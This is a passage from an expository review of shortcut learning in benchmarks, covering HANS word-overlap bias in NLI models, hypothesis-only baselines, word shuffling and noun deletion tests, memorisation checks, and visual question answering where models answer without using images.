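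The screening of participants does not seem to have produced the balance. The researchers discarded 105 of 200 workers for missing at least one of ten easy control questions, in which the hypothesis either repeated the premise or negated it. Someone who used the overlap rule would have passed these, because identical sentences share all their words and a negated sentence contains a "not" that the premise lacks. The screening probably removed careless people, which would have raised the 76%, but it would not have removed people who relied on shared words.

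The linguists' 97% rests on fewer judgements, since the three of them saw only 114 pairs each, one for every variation of the templates.

### Retraining on similar sentences

If models fail to use structure because too few MNLI examples require it, adding examples that do should help. McCoy and colleagues generated another 30,000 pairs from the same thirty templates, none of which appear in HANS, and retrained each model on MNLI plus the new pairs. The addition was about 8% of the size of MNLI.

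BERT then scored 100% in all six columns, ESIM scored 99% or 100%, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA still classified only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs correctly, as expected, because it does not use word order. BERT's accuracy on the MNLI test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but DA's fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN's from 67.0% to 63.9%.

So BERT and ESIM had been able to represent the difference all along. They might still have learned thirty templates by heart, however. To check, the researchers ran five further experiments for each model. Each time they withheld six of the thirty templates from training and tested the model on those six. Some of BERT's results were:

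| Withheld construction | Correct answer | BERT after MNLI only | BERT after MNLI and other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably ..." | not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly ..." | entailed | 100% | 96% |
| "Unless ..." or "If ..." | not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| "Because ..." or "Although ..." | entailed | 100% | 3% |
| Passive with roles reversed | not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| Passive with roles kept | entailed | 100% | 0% |

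The adverbs are a real success. BERT saw neither template in training and still learned to separate "probably" from "certainly".

The next two rows show why a score on one half of a contrast can mislead. BERT's score on one half rose from 50% to 100%, but it also stopped accepting the "because" sentences in the other half. It had mostly learned to reject any clause that follows an opening word of this kind, so the rise is not evidence of perfect transfer.

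BERT failed on passive sentences whichever kind was withheld from training. When the researchers withheld the entailed passives, the training set still contained non-entailed ones, and BERT labeled every passive in the test as non-entailed. In a separate experiment, they withheld the non-entailed passives instead, and BERT labeled every one as entailed. It seems to have learned which label went with passive sentences rather than how to work out who did what to whom. One shortcut replaced another, much as correcting for the background in UrbanCars made networks rely more on the object beside the car.

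BERT's accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100% even when it had not trained on any of them, so it did learn something about word order from the other templates. How much a model learns from extra examples evidently depends on whether it can fit them with an easier rule.

### Fine-tuned models since 2019

Training models on MNLI and testing them on HANS still gives much the same result. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT ten times and got an average accuracy of 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. The models answered "entailed" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. Since half the pairs are entailed, these figures imply an accuracy of about 97% on entailed pairs and 7% on the rest. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reported that BERT models with similar MNLI scores vary widely on HANS, so averaging over several runs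 is important.

Large language models do better after the same kind of training, but they show the same bias. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of adjustable internal numbers.) Both scored at least 92% on MNLI.

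| | HANS overall | Entailed | Not entailed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 76% | 75% | 77% | −2 |
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 55% | 97% | 12% | 85 |
| BERT (Min and colleagues) | 52% | about 97% | about 7% | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Gao and colleagues) | 70% | 100% | 39% | 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Gao and colleagues) | 72% | 99% | 45% | 54 |

Llama's overall score is only six points below the crowd workers', but its errors, unlike theirs, are almost all on one label. Training on a small part of MNLI may have made this imbalance worse, since the sample would contain only some of the 261 exceptions.

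Gao and colleagues tried to correct the bias toward shared words by describing it to the model during training. Their method shows the model each example two more times, once with a statement of the right principle and once with a statement of a misleading one. It rewards the model for fitting the answer in the first case and penalises it for doing so in the second. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 39% to 48% for Llama and from 45% to 50% for Qwen, with almost no loss on the entailed pairs. These gains are modest, given that someone must know the shortcut beforehand to use the method.

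Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, removed that requirement. A language model first proposes surface patterns from unlabelled examples and writes each pattern as a short test that a program can run. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label. A language model then rewrites sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction shifts. In a hand check of 100 rewritten pairs, the correct answer was unchanged in 94.

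The procedure selected ten patterns in MNLI, three of which were forms of word overlap that predict entailment. Removing a pattern affected BERT for nine of the ten and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, for six. The patterns whose removal had no effect were all linked to contradiction, so both models relied on overlap. This result is useful support for HANS because it comes from ordinary MNLI sentences rather than templates. The size of each effect is less certain because a rewrite often removed several patterns at once.

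In the same study, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa 74.5%. The best of several correction methods raised these scores to 65.0% and 78.6%. This method trained the main model alongside a weaker one that was given only the shortcut patterns, so the main model had less to gain from learning them. It also gave more weight to examples in which a pattern pointed to the wrong label. BERT still scored far below the 100% it had reached after training on HANS-like sentences, which suggests that discouraging a shortcut is less effective than training a model on examples where the shortcut fails.

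Zhang and Pavlick ran the reverse experiment, making the shortcut more reliable. They had a Llama-2 model write new NLI pairs, then selected a set in which every entailed pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Further training on this set drove another Llama-2 model's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs towards zero. They had expected unselected machine-written pairs to have the same effect, only weaker, but the results were inconsistent. The overlap rule was right on 92% of the relevant machine-written pairs, compared with 90% in the original data, so the new pairs favoured the rule only slightly more.

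### Language models that get only instructions

A large language model can also attempt HANS without any training on NLI. The experimenter describes the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples. Min and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o this way. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, tested three open models, which had to answer without reasoning first:

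| | MNLI, no examples | HANS, no examples | HANS, three MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 82% | not tested |

These models do much better on HANS than BERT does, and the larger ones do better than the smaller ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score of 82% is not an upper limit for language models.

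Both groups of studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. With a prompt alone, it scored 72.8% on MNLI and 65.5% on HANS. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 92.0% and 69.6%. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but fine-tuning seems to have added about 19 points on MNLI and only 4 on HANS, the diagnostic test, as one would expect if much of what the model learned from MNLI was specific to that dataset.

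Scores close to 50% are harder to interpret. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for the small model Gemma 3 1B. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), models from the OPT and OLMo2 families scored between 50% and 57% on HANS after training on 32 examples from SNLI, an older NLI collection. OLMo2 7B scored only 57% on SNLI, where guessing would give 50%. It had hardly learned the task, so we can't tell from its HANS score whether it used shortcuts. OPT 13B scored 83% on SNLI and 57% on HANS, which is much better evidence that it learned a rule that fails to carry over.

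Sun and colleagues also looked for the overlap rule in ordinary sentences. They took 3,000 MNLI pairs in which the sentences shared more than 80% of their words, with equal numbers of each label. GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" on 43.1% of them, although that was the correct label for only 33.3%. On pairs with little overlap, it answered "entailment" 31.6% of the time.

GPT-5.1's bias toward answering "entailed" when two sentences share many words is far smaller than BERT's, and some of it may come from labelling errors. Pairs with high overlap are usually entailed, so the researchers had to search for the rare ones with other labels. A search like that also collects entailed pairs that an annotator mislabelled, and GPT-5.1 would be right to disagree with those labels.

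The same paper combined overlap with four other cues that favour entailment, such as a short hypothesis or a word like "might". Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the four models in that test, scored 61% without reasoning and 63% with it. These scores probably overstate the problem. In the pairs labelled "neutral", the premise says that someone with a name like Alex has a certain job and did something, and the hypothesis says that "he" might do it. Officially, these pairs are neutral because Alex could be a woman. A reader who takes "he" to mean Alex, as many people would, gets all of them wrong and can score at most 67%.

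HANS sets shared words against structure, which is a cue conflict. Shuffling the words of a sentence suppresses structure instead, and so measures reliance. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports how much of a model's advantage over chance survives:

share kept = (accuracy after shuffling − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

When sentences in MNLI were scrambled, open language models kept 32–52% of their advantage over chance. With chance at about 33%, a model that scores 90% on the original sentences and keeps half its advantage would score about 62% on the scrambled ones. On Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to make models fail, the same models kept at most 27%.

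Models can earn a good part of their ordinary MNLI score with little or no word order, even if they never trained on MNLI. This does not show that they ignore word order when it is available. They may also reconstruct some of the scrambled sentences, as people can.

### What does a high score mean now?

A model can score 82% overall on HANS by getting 82% on both the entailed and non-entailed pairs, or by getting 100% on the entailed pairs and 64% on the non-entailed ones. Later studies often report only the overall score, which hides the difference between the halves that the dataset was designed to show.

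A model can also improve its HANS score by developing the opposite bias, toward answering "not entailed". When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, and GPT-4o answered "not entailed" more often. That helps on HANS, where the hard pairs are the non-entailed ones, but Min and colleagues rightly did not count it as better understanding.

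HANS, its templates and the program that fills them in have also been public since 2019, so a language model trained on text from the internet may have seen them. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, searched the training data of two models they had built for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in the test. They found little or no HANS text, and no sign that it had raised the scores.

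This is reassuring about those two models, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same search for GPT-4o. The search could also miss copies because many HANS sentences are shorter than eight words. A match may then have to span both premise and hypothesis, and the break between them can be formatted differently in a file and a prompt.

Training data can raise a model's score even without copies of the test pairs. The retrained BERT had never seen a HANS pair but scored 100% because it had trained on other pairs from the same templates. A few examples in the prompt may matter less. When Min and colleagues included five from the test's own training set, GPT-4o's results were about the same as without them.

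A low score on HANS is easier to trust than a high one, because exposure to the templates should make HANS easier. A model that still accepts nearly every non-entailed pair is very likely relying on something like shared words. To learn as much from a high score, researchers need new kinds of sentences in which shared words and structure conflict. McCoy and colleagues used comparisons, such as "The cat is calmer than the dog" and "The dog is calmer than the cat", which do not appear in HANS. The BERT model that scored 100% on HANS after retraining got 73% of the short non-entailed comparisons right, up from 28% before retraining. On long ones it got 33%, up from 26%.

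## How much of a reading test can be answered from part of the text?

To decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another, a model should at least have to read both. Two groups independently tested this by training classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network. Both groups compared their classifiers with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label.

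| | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67% | 69% |
| MNLI | 35% | 54% | 56% |

The word-counting program did nearly as well as the neural network, so most of the useful information must be in individual words and short phrases.

### Words that give the answer away

To find these words, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word in a hypothesis goes with each label:

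*p*(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

A word unrelated to the label would appear with each of the three labels about 33% of the time. In the SNLI count, "nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Pairs with "because" were neutral 83% of the time, and pairs with "instrument" were entailed 90% of the time. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so a classifier needs many of them to reach 67% accuracy.

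The cues probably come from how people wrote the sentences. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A worker can quickly write the first by changing "guitar" to "instrument", the second by adding a reason that the caption doesn't mention, and the third by saying that the person is asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Even the word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

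The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment, and phrases giving a purpose became a sign of neutral pairs. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the example primed the workers, which is plausible, but they did not test this by giving other workers a different example.

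Using only the hypothesis, Poliak and colleagues beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets. The biggest gain, 35 points, was on SNLI. There was no gain on three of the five datasets in which people had only labelled existing pairs.

A high score on part of the input can reflect knowledge of the world as well as careless writing or other quirks of a dataset. On one dataset that a program generated from templates, the classifier scored 87% against a baseline of 65%. It correctly accepted sentences saying that experts were sentient and rejected one saying that a campaign was, which anyone could do without a premise.

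Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on NLI data from one language model did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI, which is crowdsourced. Different language models apparently produce similar cues, which differ from those in SNLI.

### How BERT nearly matched people on an argument test

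*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then picks which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

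BERT's best run scored 77%, compared with 80% for people without training in the task and 91% for people with it. Niven and Kao found this suspicious, since BERT had only 1,210 training examples and no obvious source for the knowledge it needed about search engines and monopolies.

One cue was the word "not", which appeared in exactly one of the two assumptions in 64% of all examples. The assumption containing it was correct in 61% of those examples. Choosing that assumption whenever possible and guessing otherwise would give an accuracy of 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. In the test set, the assumption containing "not" was correct only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

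BERT's best run with only the two assumptions scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, so Niven and Kao concluded that cues account for all of the 77%. The sum is not very convincing because it combines the best runs of different models. The median score fell from 67.5% to 57.4% when BERT also received the reason.

Their other experiment provides much stronger evidence. They added a copy of each test example with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption correct. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that uses only the assumptions must choose the same one both times, so it gets exactly half the answers right. On this balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its median run scored 50.5%.

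Pairing each original example with a negated copy rules out some explanations for a score at chance. If a run still got 71% of the originals right, it would have to get only about 30% of the negated copies right to average 50.5%. We would expect this if BERT kept choosing the same assumptions after the claim changed. It is unlikely that the negated claims lowered the score by being unusual, because most of them already appeared elsewhere in the dataset.

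### Deleting the nouns and shuffling the words

Another way to remove part of the text is to delete one kind of word from both sentences. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on MNLI and then tested it on pairs without nouns. Its accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%, although many of the sentences no longer made sense. For example, it correctly labelled the pair "The had been found in a in the" and "The that was in the was powdered" as neutral.

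Some of these pairs still contain usable meaning, though. Another pair that BERT got right was "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a". A person could reasonably guess that these contradict each other without knowing what they are about.

In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues kept all the words in each sentence but moved every one to a new position. "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". They made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI sentence pair and tested RoBERTa on them. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one version.

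That figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that guessed separately on each version would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. RoBERTa's average is more informative. When it had labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly, on average.

Two NLI experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled pairs. RoBERTa had labelled all of these pairs correctly after shuffling, so it would be unfair to compare the experts' scores with RoBERTa's 100%. On the half that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly before shuffling, the experts scored 65% and 41%. The better expert's 65% was not far below RoBERTa's average of 70.7%.

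Sinha and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentences. The share of pairs with at least one shuffled version that the model labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at about 91%. RoBERTa can therefore do well on the ordinary test without being confident about shuffled text.

### Memorised pairs or surviving cues?

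As with HANS, large language models may have seen the test pairs in training and might recognise them even with words missing. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders to try to distinguish memorisation from shortcuts.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) compares MNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset that people wrote in three rounds to fool trained models, facing a stronger model after the first round. Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do worse on ANLI than on older datasets, but the paper reports that they still score 51%, 43% and 42% on the three rounds, above the 33% expected from guessing.

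Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the same measure as for shuffled sentences. They call it *R*, and it is the share of a model's advantage over chance that remains after the text is altered. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so *R* = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72%.

The table shows *R* after deleting the nouns:

| | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
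| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

The systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

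Deleting words also made some models favour a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, which would have reduced its *R* to 22%. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest. They could not do so for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so the figures for those two models may be too low.

Grok 4.7 is the exception, keeping nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It was also the only model that reasoned before answering, but one model tested on 400 pairs per task, without the correction, is too little evidence to attribute the difference to reasoning.

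Memorisation does not seem to explain these results. It should help models with pairs whose text they had seen, yet they lost more on ANLI than on MNLI, even though ANLI's premises were more likely to be in the training data. The OLMo models' training data is public, so the researchers searched an earlier version of it for 13-word runs from the test pairs. They found text from 21% of MNLI's premises, and from 72% and 71% of the Wikipedia premises in the first two rounds of ANLI.

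Within each benchmark, pairs with a known premise generally survived no better than the others. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven of 80 comparisons, where about four would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. The search could not detect paraphrases. It also covered only the kind of data the OLMo models were trained on, so the results are better evidence against memorisation for those models than for GPT-4o.

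To look for shortcuts, the researchers trained a simple classifier on MNLI's hypotheses and called a pair easy if the classifier got it right. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the rest when nouns were removed, and 10.2 points less when words were shuffled. When only nouns and verbs remained, the model lost more on the easy pairs. This deletion removes words such as "not" and "never", so the result fits the idea that those words had been helping the model on the easy pairs.

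The evidence from this split has two weaknesses. Only three of the eight language models showed the pattern clearly on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost more on the easy pairs when the nouns were missing. The reversal is also hard to interpret, because deleting "not" changes what a sentence means, so even a model that read every sentence properly would lose accuracy.

### New pairs that no model had seen

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then made 368 new pairs, taking the premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote most of the hypotheses in two styles. The first style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the second avoided known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those where the volunteers agreed with the intended answer. This left 168 MNLI-style pairs and 148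 cue-free ones, plus 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

The classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style pairs and 41.9% on the pairs meant to be cue-free. This confirms that the second set has fewer of MNLI's cues, though a few remain.

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). None of the models could have memorised these pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the cue-free ones (62–74%).

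This is good evidence that models can cope with missing words without having memorised the test, and that MNLI's style of writing makes this easier. It does not show that hypothesis cues explain the whole effect, because *R* without nouns, averaged over the eight models, was 61% on the MNLI-style pairs and still 48% on the cue-free ones. Some of the advantage that remained on the cue-free pairs may come from other shortcuts, such as shared words, and some from meaning that is still in the sentences.

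Hypothesis cues don't fully explain the difference between MNLI and ANLI either. When six of the language models saw only the hypothesis, they kept an average of about 28% of their advantage on each benchmark. ANLI seems to depend more on details. Deleting numbers reduced Qwen3.8's advantage by 3% on MNLI and 32% on ANLI.

When given the full text, the eight models labelled 93–98% of the cue-free pairs correctly. These pairs are probably easier than average, since the researchers discarded any that a volunteer disputed, but a model that depended on the cues could not have scored so high. The models can evidently make these inferences without the usual cues, so they do not need the shortcut that MNLI permits.

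A model can also answer without part of the text if it already knows the answer. Five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance on a set of yes/no questions in biomedicine when researchers removed the evidence passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always answering "yes", so the questions contained no obvious cues. The models most likely relied on their knowledge of biomedicine.

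### Does a model with the full text still use the cue?

Success on part of the input shows only that a cue exists, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues tested whether three models that received both sentences relied on such cues. They called a pair hard if their hypothesis-only classifier got it wrong, and easy if it got it right. The best model scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

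The gap suggests some reliance on the classifier's cues, but a model that used only those cues would have scored 0% on the hard pairs. Those pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous sentences, and they may still contain shortcuts. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT the last noun of the premise as well, it solved 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. In one pair, the noun "camera" helped it reject "The young boy is crying". Feng and colleagues regard this as a meaningless cue, though a person might also guess that a child facing a camera is smiling.

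Rewriting the premise is a more direct test, and the full-input model that Srikanth and Rudinger tested usually gave the answer that fit the new premise. A model that only counted words and short phrases got 16% of the rewritten SNLI pairs right, so the edits had not just introduced new give-away words. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that results varied with the task and the dataset. Some models trained on the full input still relied on cues in one part of it.

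*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested RoBERTa with premises that contained no useful information. Its accuracy was 23.3 points higher on SNLI's easy hypotheses than on the hard ones, where it did worse than guessing. Cues in the hard hypotheses must have pushed it towards wrong answers. But this shows only how RoBERTa behaves when the premise is uninformative. It may normally use the premise first and rely on the hypothesis only when the premise doesn't help.

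Newer models can sometimes work out the missing text. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on a set of school science questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The models' written reasoning often included a guess at the question. On the science questions, this guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it did not. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models might have seen some of the questions in training. Still, inferring a question from its answers takes some knowledge of science, which the test is partly meant to measure.

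Other answers came from shortcuts. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which would also be correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

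## Do models that answer questions about images use the image?

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced visual question answering, the task of answering questions about images, with a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. A model could guess many of the answers without looking at the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%, because the people who wrote the questions could see the image and rarely asked about things that weren't in it.

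To make guessing harder, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers 24 pictures similar to the original for each question. The workers had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both the original and the chosen picture, so it gets at least one wrong. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable picture, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow.

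In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the common answers differ between the training and test sets. They grouped questions with the same opening words and answer, then put each whole group in one set or the other. In one version, "tennis" was the most common sport in the training set and "skiing" was the most common in the test set.

The table compares a model that received only the questions with MCB, which also received the images and had won a 2016 competition on the original dataset:

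| Training questions | Test questions | Question only | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48% | 60% |
| Original | Paired | 41% | 54% |
| Paired | Paired | 43% | 59% |
| Shifted answers | Shifted answers | 16% | 36% |

Goyal and colleagues took the six-point drop on the paired questions as confirmation that models had been exploiting the wording of the questions. Part of MCB's score evidently did come from guessable answers. But it beat the question-only model by 12 points on the original questions and 13 on the paired ones, so it was using the images as much on both sets.

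When the distribution of answers changed between training and test, MCB got only 41% of the yes/no questions right. Random guessing would get about 50%, so something in the questions must have pointed the model towards the wrong answer. The test is harsh, though, because if every training question with a certain opening had the answer "no", nothing in training would have taught the model to use the image for those questions.

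### Describing images that aren't there

Today's vision-language models have learned far more than MCB did, and they can describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without attaching an image. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included the kind of instructions evaluators often add, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

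Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. Some included licence plate numbers. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose patients from medical images that were missing, it named diseases more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. Its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed, the model could therefore produce an alarming report about an image it never received.

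Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates of 57–75% in 14 models. They reduced the rate to about 6–7% with a detector that checks how well the question matches the image and withholds the answer if the match is poor. The detector protects users from answers about missing or unrelated images, but it cannot determine whether a model used a matching image.

Mirages are often correct, because many test questions give away their answers. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

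mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, it averaged 70–80% and tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks. The score doesn't correct for lucky guesses, so a model that gets 70% on a yes/no test with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 67%. Guessing would get about 20%, so GPT-5.1 kept about 52% of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed, which is still a lot for a test of reading medical images.

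Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy the images added, but their own results include an exception. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the questions correctly without images, and the images added 37 percentage points.

In another experiment, GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in only five. The researchers suggest that a model uses hidden patterns when it answers as if there were an image, but not when it is told to guess. It may also just put less effort into a guess, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Benchmark designers who look for questions that can be answered without the image by asking models to guess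 will probably miss some.

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on the text of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model came out a year before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test.

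It did have a public training set of about 573,000 questions from the same source, which the radiologists had not studied. So the result is weak evidence about the radiologists' skill, but it shows how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers.

### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which first gives every model in a comparison the questions without the images. It then removes each question that any of the models answered correctly and compares the models on the rest. With three models, this left 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score fell from 76% to 67% on MMMU-Pro and from 62% to 15% on MicroVQA.

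B-Clean also discards many good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions by luck (1 − 0.8³). The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because they include those whose wording suggests a wrong answer and any with a mistake in the answer key. The 15% is therefore a poor estimate of how well GPT-5.1 reads microscope images, and Asadi and colleagues recommend the scores only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

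In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried repairing questions as well as removing them. On six medical datasets, open models averaged 63% with the full input, 54% without the images and 30% with only the answer options. In 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. Rewriting the options to remove this cue lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Because the images stayed the same, the drop is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a score without images, although the rewriting may also have made some wrong options more plausible.

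They also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which models scored 5% without the images. Guessing would score higher, so the selection probably favoured questions with misleading text, as B-Clean does.

Removing every image can also miss a shortcut. Some questions come with several images that the model should compare, but one image is enough to answer them. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, checked 32,688 such questions from 19 benchmarks. A single image settled 21.2% of them and the question alone settled another 3.0%. To measure the effect on models, they turned all but one image grey and calculated

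share recovered = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

The median accuracy across 23 open models was 78% on a sample of the questions that failed the check and 18% on those that passed. Models seem to rely on single images even when they shouldn't. On the questions that passed, 75–85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer the same model had given from one image. Picking wrong options at random would produce a match about half the time.

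### Knowledge or patterns in the test?

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut that let a model answer without the image. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from what the model learned before the test, and statistical shortcuts come from regularities in the test's own questions and answers. VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos of rooms, allows both. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video from the usual height of refrigerators, and it can answer "2" to every counting question and be right over half the time.

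Brown and colleagues use a Test-set Stress-Test to measure how much a model can gain from statistical shortcuts. They discard the images or videos and split the questions at random into five parts. Then they train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts and test it on the fifth. They do this five times, holding out a different part each time, so every question is answered by a model that did not train on it. Finally, they compare the average score with the same model's score before this training.

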